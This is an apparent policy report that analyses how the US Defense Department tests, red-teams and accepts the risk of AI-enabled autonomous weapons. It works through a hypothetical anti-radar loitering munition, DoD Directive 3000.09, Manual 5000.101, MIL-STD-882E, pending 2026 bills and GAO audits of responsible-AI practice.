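An enemy who discovers that the munition is weak in foggy, wooded hills can put radars and decoys there and wait for fog, just as the radar crews learn to switch off their transmitters. The failure rate in use then rises from 0.28% toward 10%.

The calculation fails at its first step because it treats past flights as a random sample of future ones, whereas the directive's "adaptive adversaries" change the conditions after seeing earlier results. The average failure rate then matters less than the worst rate among the conditions the enemy is able and willing to create. More flights against last year's tactics only make the estimate of last year's average more precise. Testing all 36 known combinations separately helps more, but the enemy may create a new one.

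Department of Defense policy calls for using the latest intelligence in operational testing and considering the full range of threats expected during a weapon's life, including threats that use AI. Intelligence is a good guide to the equipment an enemy owns, but it is less useful for predicting what a radar crew will try after a new munition destroys nearby radars, because the crew doesn't yet know what it will do.

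Some claims still hold, such as those about the limits on area and time. These limits depend on a simple monitor with few inputs, so engineers can analyze what an enemy could do to each input instead of sampling it. A program can also limit a claim to a certain period. The munition may do well for its first few hundred flights, before the enemy has learned much, and a commander could plan around that.

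### Naming a red team in the requirement

If testers can't sample the enemy's choices, the program can hire a red team to make them. The requirement then has to state the team's budget and access as well as its time. For the munition, with invented figures, it could read:

"A red team of eight people, chosen by testers outside the program, shall have 90 days, $2 million, six munitions to examine, the operators' manual and recordings of 50 flights, but no source code. The team shall select up to three tactics that a radar crew could learn within a week. Against each tactic, the munition shall fly 59 times without attacking a civilian radar and shall hit an enemy radar on at least 42 of those flights."

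The 59 flights rule out a rate of mistaken attacks above 5%, with 95% confidence, for that tactic. The other figures make the directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" concrete. A tactic that costs more than the radars it protects is hardly practicable, so the budget should be related to what an enemy would spend. The 90 days should reflect how long the enemy will have before the next software update. Access is the item a program is most likely to set too low. The munition ditches when it loses its link or nears the edge of its box, so an enemy will probably recover some more or less intact, and the team should have some too.

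The separate flights against each nominated tactic guard against false discoveries. If the team tries 200 ideas on a munition that fails at random 1% of the time, about two will seem to work by chance.

A pass shows only that this team, with these resources, did not find a tactic that beat the limits. It does not give the probability of failure in war. Safe ratings have the same limitation. Makers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled person with listed tools, and buyers find the rating useful although it does not measure how many burglars there are or what tools they own.

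The strength of a pass as evidence also depends on how good the team is at finding weaknesses. The program could measure this by planting ten known weaknesses in a practice version of the software. If the team finds only four, it probably has about a 40% chance of finding any given weakness, and a munition with three would have a 22% chance of passing with none of them found. A tactic that works is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one reproducible failure shows that the weakness exists. Even a good pass should expire, perhaps after a year or as soon as an enemy is known to have captured a munition.

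There is little official guidance on what such a team should get. Slides from the Pentagon's operational test office (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*) listed requirements for AI red teams among the subjects that still needed research. They also identified the risk that the services would field AI-enabled systems before testers could define adequate tests for them.

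Engineers can also work backward from the losses they want to prevent. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried this on a drone's ability to hand control back from its AI, tracing how electronic attack, deceived sensors or lost communications could lead to the loss of the mission or a breach of the AI principles. Each chain of events suggests a starting point for a test and sometimes a requirement. The researchers called their case a rough sketch, but the method has an advantage here because engineers can use it without knowing how likely the enemy is to start any of the chains.

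### What DoD Manual 5000.101 asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the rules for testing AI in realistic conditions. It took effect on December 9, 2024, together with Instruction 5000.98. It covers operational testing and live fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does.

| Subject | What the manual requires | What a program still has to decide |
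|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and a list of those to re-evaluate after fielding | The value of each that counts as a pass |
| Data | A withheld test set that represents operations and includes examples unlike the training data | How many recordings of each radar type, and how unlike |
| Realistic conditions | Test cases for surroundings that may push the system outside its expected limits | Which surroundings, and how many flights in each |
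| Attacks on the AI | Attempts to corrupt its data, deceive it, or extract information from it | The attackers' time, money and access |
| After fielding | A monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and criteria that trigger new tests | How large a change triggers a test |

Recall is the share of enemy radars that the munition recognizes. Precision is the share of the objects it identifies as enemy radars that really are. At the lenient setting described earlier, recall was 95%, but precision in the crowded box was only about 66%. Reporting both figures would therefore have revealed a problem that testers could not see by checking only for a minimum recall.

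The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. The fourth is the hidden set described earlier, which is supposed to grow over time. It may contain synthetic data, so a munition's "independent" test could consist partly of computer-generated radar signals. Test plans have to state which data are real.

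Testers must also measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. These measures resemble the directive's provisions on unintended engagements and operators. The five AI principles are also on the list, but for specifics the manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which contains questions but no pass marks.

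The manual sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy, number of trials or confidence level. It leaves the required performance to the process that sets each weapon's requirements. This is reasonable for a document that covers everything from maintenance software to missiles, but a program can follow the manual faithfully and still not know whether its munition passed.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Its procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. The manual covers the munition's recognition software, but it would not cover software trained by reinforcement learning to search the box. Instruction 5000.98 would still apply to the weapon as a whole.

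Both documents appear to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as recent as July 10, 2026, includes the manual and records no changes to it. A newer Department of War instruction directs providers of cyber capabilities to test in accordance with Instruction 5000.98. Both documents may soon change, however, because GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year.

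### Performance when conditions change

Figures on how much performance a weapon's AI loses between development and the field would help a program decide how far to trust its own test results. No such figures seem to be public for weapons that find targets by themselves. The obvious place to look is the reports that the Pentagon's operational test office has taken off its website. Supporters of every approach therefore lack the evidence that would do most to settle the question.

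A small experiment by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center shows how the loss can arise. The researchers built a virtual detection system from a lens, a camera and an object-recognition model. They damaged pixels to imitate manufacturing faults, dimmed the image to imitate wear, and doubled or halved the resolution to imitate a change of camera. These simulated hardware changes altered how well the AI performed. The researchers didn't report the size of the effect, and they said the setup should be calibrated against a real detection system.

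A munition's antenna may have aged for five years in a crate, or the manufacturer may have switched suppliers. Test flights with new munitions would not cover either case, and checking that the software was unchanged would not detect them. A program could take 30 munitions from storage each year and fly them against the targets used to test new ones.

The same study found that some developers of AI-based electronic warfare systems doubted that ground facilities could produce a realistic enough environment. All three established programs that the researchers spoke to had moved or were moving to flight testing. The researchers thought flight tests were representative enough but could not be as rigorous as ground tests. A program whose developers distrust ground facilities may therefore end up with a few dozen realistic flights instead of a few thousand less realistic ground runs.

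Testing can measure the gap between a weapon's performance in the laboratory and in the field, although not very precisely. Suppose a munition recognizes 95% of 2,000 recorded radar signals in the laboratory and 84% of radars on 100 flights. The drop is 11 percentage points, but with so few flights the true figure could be from about 4 to 18. Laboratory results would be a fair guide to field performance if the drop were 4 points, but at 18 the program would have to rethink every threshold it had checked in the laboratory.

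### What simulation adds

Simulation seems to offer a solution, because a computer could run 29,956 flights of the munition in a weekend. It can also recreate settings that no test range would allow, such as a crowded port with dozens of civilian radars, and repeat a near miss with one detail changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible if testers can automate it or use a realistic simulation in which they have high confidence.

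Those 29,956 flights would show that the simulated munition fails less than once in 10,000 simulated flights. Suppose the simulator leaves out some effect, such as reflections from wet ground, that makes the real munition fail once in 200 flights. The simulated flights will never reveal this problem, and 60 live flights have only a 26% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 598 live flights. A program that checks its simulator only by comparing successes and failures therefore has the same shortage of live flights that led it to use simulation.

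Engineers can test a simulator better by checking its predictions for each part of the system. Every live flight yields thousands of readings of signal strength, position error and recognition score. If the simulator predicts an average recognition score of 0.91 at a distance of 3 km and the flights produce 0.78, the engineers will see the error within a few flights, long before the munition misses a target. They should make this comparison on flights they did not use to build the simulator, and in the conditions where they plan to use it, because a simulator that is accurate for a desert may be inaccurate for a harbor.

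Under Department of Defense rules, simulation complements live data, and a program must verify and validate its simulator and have it accredited, meaning that an official accepts it for a stated use. For AI, the check must focus on how faithfully the simulator represents the system's performance and surroundings. Testers must also record which versions of the simulator's hardware and software they used. A separate manual, 5000.102, is devoted to the subject. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that highly realistic environments are too expensive for the average facility and called for research on how much realism is enough. Until that question is answered, an official who accredits a simulator for studying rare failures is relying largely on engineering judgment.

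GAO wants the department to require repeated testing with digital twins. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. Engineers could add data from each exercise and each captured enemy radar to a munition's twin, which would keep it more accurate than a simulator that was accredited once and never revised. The twin would still include only the enemy tactics that someone had thought to add. A red team could use it to try thousands of tactics cheaply, and the program could then save its live flights for the few that worked and for the conditions where the twin's predictions have been least reliable.

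## Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Suppose the program flies enough trials, with a good enough simulator, to establish that the example munition causes 5 unintended engagements in every 10,000 flights. The results don't show whether that rate is acceptable, so someone has to decide how much harm to risk for a military purpose. The directive divides that decision among many officials and puts none of them clearly in charge of how well the AI itself must perform.

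### How the directive divides the work

Section 2 of the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives a large share of the responsibility to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the department's chief technology officer. This official oversees the metrics for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability, and the testable requirements for "all non-AI elements". The Chief Digital and AI Officer, who heads CDAO, defines what counts as a requirement and what counts as testable when a program has to show that its AI follows the ethics principles. The two officials write the requirements for the principles together.

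On the example munition, the area monitor is a non-AI element, so its requirements fall to the Under Secretary. Requirements for training-data records come from the traceable principle, so the two officials share them. The requirement to recognize 90% of enemy radars is on neither official's list. The division also depends on the design. If the contractor replaced the munition's conventional navigation software with a neural network, the requirement for an accurate position would no longer be on the Under Secretary's list, although the commander would still need the same accuracy.

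One other clause might fill the gap. It says the Under Secretary also oversees research priorities for autonomy, "including" new test methods and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomous functions in weapons. This could mean that the Under Secretary must set those thresholds, which would cover the recognition software, or only that the Under Secretary must rank that work among other research.

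The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff "assesses" military requirements for these weapons, including key performance parameters, but assessing a 90% recognition rate is different from choosing it. That leaves the choice to the service that wants the munition, which designs and tests it and, since the department closed JCIDS, sets most of its own requirements. This may be sensible, because the service knows what it needs the munition to do. But it also pays for the tests and suffers if the program is late, so it has reasons to choose a figure that the munition can reach.

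A service also has some influence over whether senior officials review a weapon at all. The directive calls for programs to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the working group that supports the reviewers advises on exemptions only when a service or agency asks.

### What the officials have published

| Official | Duty under the directive | Main public guidance since 2023 | What it leaves open |
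|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Metrics for developmental testing, requirements for non-AI elements, minimum thresholds | Two guidebooks on developmental testing (2025) | Any minimum level of risk or reliability |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Requirements and testability for the principles, guidance on testing AI | The Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | What score passes |
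| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Standards for operational tests and for data from fielded weapons | Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 (2024) | The required performance, which the manual leaves to the requirements process |

None of these documents contains minimum thresholds of risk or reliability for autonomous weapons, nearly four years after the directive called for them. The department may have set some in documents it hasn't released, in which case contractors without the right clearance can't design to them. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the directive's process had started and that its rigor was "being put into practice", but that the details were not unclassified. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming"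 about how it applies the directive.

In August 2025 the department placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so one of the two officials who were supposed to collaborate now reports to the other. They may agree sooner as a result, but CDAO is less able to object. An October 2026 release calls the office the Super Intelligence Office. A new name would not by itself cancel the duties that the 2023 directive assigns to the Chief Digital and AI Officer. It is unclear whether anyone in the renamed office is still writing requirements for the principles.

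The June 2026 White House memorandum also involves the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). It orders the Secretary of War to submit standard methods for testing national security AI "through the NSA Director". The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required", so even with a good standard method, someone would still have to specify what the munition is required to do.

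### How Military Standard 882E assigns risk

The directive cites one official method for deciding who may accept a risk. It requires the services to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's 2012 system safety standard for all kinds of equipment. The directive names edition E, so if a later edition replaces it, a program will have to check which one its contract cites.

Under the standard, engineers list the hazards and rate the severity of each as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. The catastrophic category includes any death and any loss of at least $10 million. The engineers then rate each hazard's probability as frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable, with a further level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

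Department policy determines who may accept each level of risk. The service's top acquisition official decides on high risks, the program executive officer (who oversees a group of programs) on serious risks, and the program manager on medium and low risks. A representative of the future users must also formally agree to accept high and serious risks. It is unclear whether the new manager for unmanned systems, whose post Williams described, will take over any of these decisions.

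The table applies the method to the hazard that the munition attacks a civilian radar. It uses the standard's example probability bands and treats a munition's single combat flight as its whole life.

| Chance of a mistaken attack on one flight | If the attack could kill someone (catastrophic) | If it could only destroy equipment worth $1 million to $10 million (critical) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 10,000 (occasional) | High: the service's top acquisition official | Serious: the program executive officer |
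| 5 in 10,000 (remote) | Serious: the program executive officer | Medium: the program manager |
| Less than 1 in a million (improbable) | Medium: the program manager | Medium: the program manager |

The choice of severity category can matter as much as the error rate. Many weather radars run unattended, so an engineer might class a mistaken attack on one as critical. At 5 mistaken attacks in 10,000 flights, the program manager could accept the risk alone. If a technician might be at the site, a more senior official would have to accept the risk at that same rate, and the users would have to agree.

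The probability bands are also wide. "Remote" runs from just under 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, so a munition that makes 9 mistaken attacks in 10,000 flights gets the same label as one 100 times safer. The earlier assurance case's limit of 1 in 1,000 falls on the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" and counts as occasional, which makes the hazard a high risk if someone could die. To lower the risk to medium, the program would have to show a rate below 1 in a million. If it relied on trials alone, that would take about 3 million flights without a mistaken attack.

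No risk level requires a program to stop. A program with a high risk can continue if a more senior official accepts the risk and the users' representative agrees. The standard is fairly clear about who decides, but the official who accepts the risk has no number to compare it with.

The 882E standard also counts harm but not missed targets. A munition that never attacked anything would do very well under it, but the directive says that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging. The program can't use the standard to balance avoiding failures against engaging targets, because recognizing too few enemy radars isn't a safety hazard as the standard defines it.

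It does give useful advice on reducing risk. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by design, then to reduce it by design or with safety devices, and only then turn to warnings, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. In the assurance case, the munition's error rate fell mainly because intelligence staff surveyed the civilian radars, which is a procedure. The munition enforces the keep-out circles automatically, but they protect only the radars that the survey found, so a safety engineer would be right to ask for better recognition software too.

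### What "level of rigor" means for software

Because engineers can seldom estimate how often a particular software function will fail, the standard replaces probability, for software, with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines how much safety work the developers must do, which the standard calls the level of rigor.

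| Software on or around the munition | Its control over a hazard that could kill | Index | Required safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition software, radio link cut | Acts with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Recognition software, with time for an independent safeguard to stop a dive | Acts, but something else can intervene | 1 | The same |
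| Planning tool that shows operators the wind forecast | Informs decisions only | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Software that formats the maintenance log | None | 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the classification |

The standard calls the kinds of control in the first two rows "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous". In 882E these words describe whether there is time for something else to prevent the accident, while in the directive they describe who selects the target. For a hazard that could kill someone, it makes no difference whether the munition's stop command makes its recognition software semi-autonomous in the 882E sense, because both categories lead to index 1.

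Suppose two contractors build recognition software for the munition. One version mistakes 0.5% of civilian radars for enemy ones, and the other mistakes 5%. If both contractors analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out the safety tests, they achieve the same level of rigor. The tests would probably reveal the difference in error rates, but the standard doesn't specify which rate passes. If a contractor skips the required work, the program must record the software's contribution as a high risk. Doing all the work removes that entry, however the software performs, but the program still has to get an error rate from trials before it can use the first table.

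Some of the tasks, such as code analysis, fit machine learning poorly. In conventional software, an engineer can find the line that sets a limit wrongly. But a recognition model's behavior depends mostly on a very large set of learned numbers, so reading the program that multiplies them won't reveal that the model confuses one manufacturer's weather radars with targets. Code analysis is still worth doing for the rest of the munition. For example, it could catch a 30-minute clock that restarts with every search, an error that might never show up in a few hundred flights.

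### What Congress already requires

Three laws keep Congress informed about how the department uses the directive but don't dictate the department's decisions. The fiscal year 2024 defense authorization act requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the department finished its revision by the September 3 deadline, the committees should have heard about it by early October, even if the public did not.

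The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added the waiver rule mentioned earlier. Each waiver notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, according to *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defense acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The same provision adds legal reviews to the yearly report, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

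Basumallik and colleagues point out that the rule on waivers requires the department to estimate a waiver's duration, but not to tell the committees if it later extends the waiver. A munition fielded under a waiver estimated to last six months could still be in use under it three years later. They recommend that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its estimate, and regular updates for any waiver with no end date.

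The 2026 act's framework for assessing AI models comes closer to a standard because it must include performance standards and testing procedures, but Congress set no performance thresholds itself. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. If the services trained only 300 people to operate the example munition, its recognition software might not count as major, but a popular program for summarizing documents would. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the department's most powerful systems may have few users, and it is unclear how the department would assess those.

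### What the 2026 bills would change

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the clearest about who decides. It would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, mainly for local defense, intercepting surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal force against equipment. The example munition fits none of these because it attacks radars, not missiles in flight. The department would have to ask Congress for permission and could field the munition only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The permission would expire after three years.

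Congress would then be accepting the risk, but the bill doesn't require the department to tell Congress how large it is. The request must include a statement of military necessity, the limits on use, a legal opinion, a plan to reduce risks and a description of the human judgment involved, but it need not include an error rate. For high-consequence AI in general, an official at or above the level of under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had completed testing "sufficient to assess" performance, a condition that a munition would meet even if it did badly in a thorough test.

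Senator Schiff's bill would make it a legal requirement to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. The department can now drop that order by revising its own directive. The bill would also require CDAO's testing guidance to include a red-team assessment under realistic conditions, and the department would have to develop "assurance benchmarks" for reliability, robustness, security and the performance of operators and machines together. Tests would have to include realistic civilian presence and behavior. For the munition, that might mean civilian radars that switch on and off or move during the trial.

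Under the bill, reviewers would have to verify before fielding that the weapon's outcomes are "sufficiently accurate". This would add an explicit accuracy requirement, which the directive's second review lacks, but again without a number. The bill's section on testable requirements also sets no deadline. Like the directive, it assigns the work to the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office now seems to have another name.

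The bill would also change what testers count as an unintended engagement. Its definition restores the phrase "resulting in damage to", whose removal Human Rights Watch criticized, so testers would find it harder to ignore damage to things nobody aimed at. A program would therefore need to know which definition applied before comparing its error rate with a threshold.

The versions of both bills introduced in June had gone no further than referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act is a likelier route into law, because Congress passes one every year. The committee's draft would write the directive's senior review into law and specify criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft closely follows a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.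 The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters evidently don't see the rules as a way to stop autonomous weapons.

The House version is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and terminate the use of force. They also note that the Senate version doesn't address the directive's waiver. It is therefore unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive the senior review if a statute required it.

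Neither account mentions a numerical threshold in either version. As of July 2026, the House and Senate had not agreed on a common text, so the contents of the final act are uncertain. The Senate committee's plan for a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses may be the most useful provision for setting a threshold. Near misses are more common than mistaken attacks, and officials can count them before anyone is hurt. For example, if operators had stopped 12 dives on civilian radars in 3,000 exercise flights, officials could roughly estimate how often the munition makes that mistake and how much they rely on operators to catch it.

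### A central threshold or one for each program

If each program sets its own threshold, nobody may notice the combined risk. Suppose ten programs each accept 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights, and each flies 2,000 munitions in the same war. Each program manager would expect about 2 unintended engagements, which may seem tolerable for a weapon that saves aircrews, but the people living in the area would experience about 20.

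Senator Gallego warned in a letter that a single incident could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, DefenseScoop reported. A munition's program manager is badly placed to weigh the loss of an air base, and the severity categories in 882E cover only injury, financial loss and environmental damage. The Under Secretary for Policy, who takes part in both senior reviews, is better placed to consider it.

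A central threshold has its own problems, and the first is deciding what to count. A limit of 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights allows more risk over the life of a reusable weapon than over that of a single-use munition. The munition flies once, but a reusable armed drone might fly 200 times, which at exactly that limit would give it about an 18% chance of causing at least one unintended engagement during its life. Officials could set the limit per hour or per target destroyed instead, but each choice favors some weapons over others. For example, a limit per hour would favor a drone that spends most of its time far from any civilians.

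A single figure could also be far too strict for a ship's last defense against missiles and too lenient for a weapon used near towns. If Congress wrote the figure into law, changing it would be slow. For this reason, Basumallik and colleagues think it understandable that Congress avoided fixed thresholds for AI models. They suggest that more prescriptive rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them.

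The directive's phrase "minimum thresholds" suggests a reasonable division of labor. Central officials could set a ceiling on unintended engagements for each class of weapon, along with the way to count them and the confidence a program must show. Each program would choose its own figures for recognition, search area and reprogramming time, and could set a stricter limit on unintended engagements if its mission allowed. A hypothetical rule might read:

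"A loitering munition that attacks equipment shall cause no more than 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights, shown with 90% confidence for each type of area where the service intends to use it. Only the officials who conduct the senior review may accept a higher rate, in writing, for up to 12 months."

Under this rule, a munition with a rate of 2 in 1,000 could still reach the troops in an emergency, but three named officials would have to accept the higher rate, and the program would have to ask them again a year later. Under 882E, the service's top acquisition official could accept the same hazard once a representative of the future users had formally agreed. The munition would still have to pass the directive's senior review.

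The 1 in 1,000 ceiling is the weak point, because without public data on how these weapons perform in the field, officials could easily choose a limit that no useful munition can meet or one that every munition passes. They could start with a provisional figure and correct it in the yearly review of the directive that the White House has ordered. That would work only if the services reported their failures and near misses honestly, and a service whose munition is close to the ceiling would have a reason not to report them honestly.

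## Do programs write the principles into their requirements?

A limit on unintended engagements would matter only if each program wrote it into its own specification, so that testers could fail a weapon for exceeding it. Programs have been able to do the same with the five principles since 2020. The best public evidence on whether they have comes from GAO, whose auditors can question program officials and read documents that outsiders don't see.

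GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on October 14, 2026, reviews how the Defense Department applies its responsible AI guidance. The Senate had requested the review in a report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, so each part counted equally. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

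The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). At least some of the projects resembled the example munition's software. Eisner's NPR article, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), describes systems that identify targets, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. Three of the ten projects involved target recognition or counter-camouflage.

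| Subject | What officials answered | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said theirs were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets" | Whether the other projects have thresholds that a system can fail |
| Risks | Six had "identified risk(s)" of use "in an operational environment", and four had not | Whether anyone reduced the risks, or looked for them |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected continuous monitoring, and three answered "don't know" | What would trigger a retest, and who would pay for it |
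| Oversight | Nine organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done so for oversight activities | Whether anyone can stop a project |

EconoTimes interprets the first row to mean that four of the ten projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, which would leave at most six that had any.

Even so, "aligned" is vague. If the munition's specification said "The system shall comply with the DoD AI Ethical Principles," an official could truthfully call its requirements aligned, although no test could show that the munition violated that sentence. Another specification might require the munition to ditch within 60 seconds of losing its link, without mentioning a principle or tenet. The official in charge might say its requirements were not aligned, although this one does far more to make the munition governable. The number of projects without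 testable requirements could therefore be higher or lower than four. To find out, auditors would have to collect each requirement's text, threshold and latest test result.

Six of the ten officials reported a risk, which is partly a good sign, because reporting one is what CDAO's Toolkit asks for. The answers from the four who had identified none are harder to interpret. Their systems may be harmless, or so new that nobody has looked for risks, but it would be surprising if a target-recognition system had no risks in combat.

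The three "don't know" answers may point to a gap in the designs as well. If an official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system, its specification probably doesn't require monitoring equipment.

 

### How far ten answers go

GAO cautioned that its sample cannot show how common these problems are. CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects across the department in February 2026 and told GAO that the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the department-wide share.

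The survey still shows that some projects had not built responsible AI into their requirements four years after the tenets committed the department to doing so in "all applicable AI requirements", though their officials may have considered the commitment inapplicable. The unfavorable answers are probably more reliable than the favorable ones, because an official has little reason to invent a failing. But an official who barely knows the tenets might also answer no, and officials told GAO that better access to people who understand the guidance would help them.

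Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the principles. Some of the four answers may come from projects that had not yet written their requirements and so could not have aligned them with the principles. Being at an early stage is a weaker excuse for a weapon close to formal development, because the first senior review at that point checks for plans to follow the principles.

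Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The obligation is firmer for weapons because the directive requires their AI to follow the Pathway. In that document, the Department of Defense wrote that all its components "must ensure" that their AI aligns with the principles. A team building target-recognition software for the munition could not treat the principles as optional while the 2023 directive remained in force, but it would still have to work out what to write in the specification.

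The officials answered before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so the survey can't show what effect faster fielding has had. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A repeat survey in 2027 might not show the effect either, because more officials could answer yes under the new definition without having changed their requirements.

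### The shortage of people and tools

CDAO writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies have to apply it. By February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of the ten posts that a 2023 memo authorized. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured. The department's working council on responsible AI, where the services could have compared requirements, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap, which covered most of the survey period, on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

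Bot Mutiny reports two answers that bear directly on weapons. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a munition's program would probably keep its target list and recognition rates. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Auditors trying to reproduce the munition's decisions under the earlier traceability requirement would face the same problem.

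CDAO's records showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort still incomplete in April 2026, so the department had finished about 55%. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's targets of 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 84% by the end of 2026. It also reports GAO's finding that CDAO counted completed tasks but had no metrics for whether programs were practicing responsible AI. The department could therefore finish all 64 lines of effort without learning whether any munition had a testable requirement for traceability.

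GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but as of October 22 it had carried out neither, a GAO representative told NPR. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations about AI staffing and collaboration. These steps might give programs better advice, but neither recommendation to CDAO would require a program to put a principle into its specification.

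### What GAO found in AI contracts

A requirement binds a contractor only if it appears in the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements, so the study is stronger evidence of what agencies wrote down than a survey would be. Its weakness is again the sample, which GAO chose for variety. Only four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, the Army's Project Linchpin for AI infrastructure and testing, the image-analysis program Maven, and Cyclops, which helps the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle with targeting.

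Maven uses AI to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and requirements for model performance before they award follow-on contracts.

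Maven delivered software early and wrote better requirements once officials knew what users needed, so supporters of fielding first could cite it as a success. But the government had little to enforce under the first contracts. People also check what Maven's software finds, whereas the example munition would act on its own mistakes. As a compromise, a program can give several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones, as Maven's officials did.

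Testing terms can also depend on which contract an agency uses. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought AI for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. The existing contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the software after the award. If a service bought the munition's recognition software this way, it might have to pay extra for the 90-day checks described earlier, or do them without the contractor's help.

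Another FEMA team found that a model for assessing damage from storms and other disasters often confused types of dwelling. The team also expected errors in regions unlike those in the training images. It told the vendor but did not document the problem, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might not have learned of it. A munition trained on one region's civilian radars could also make errors in other regions, and units there would need a written warning.

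Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble establishing rights to data and intellectual property. Maven's program held a two-day meeting on these rights for legal, program and contracting staff, and its officials still wanted more training. FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. For the munition, the contract would need to give testers the training records, flight recordings and recognition scores, and let them show these to outside auditors. If officials seek these rights only after the award, they will have to negotiate with a company that no longer has competitors.

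The department buys many prototypes through "other transaction agreements" instead of standard contracts. These agreements are generally exempt from federal acquisition rules and attract companies that don't usually sell to the military. GAO warns that they do not always include the usual protections, so officials have to decide which ones to add. A munition's prototype agreement might leave out the right to test data because nobody asked for it.

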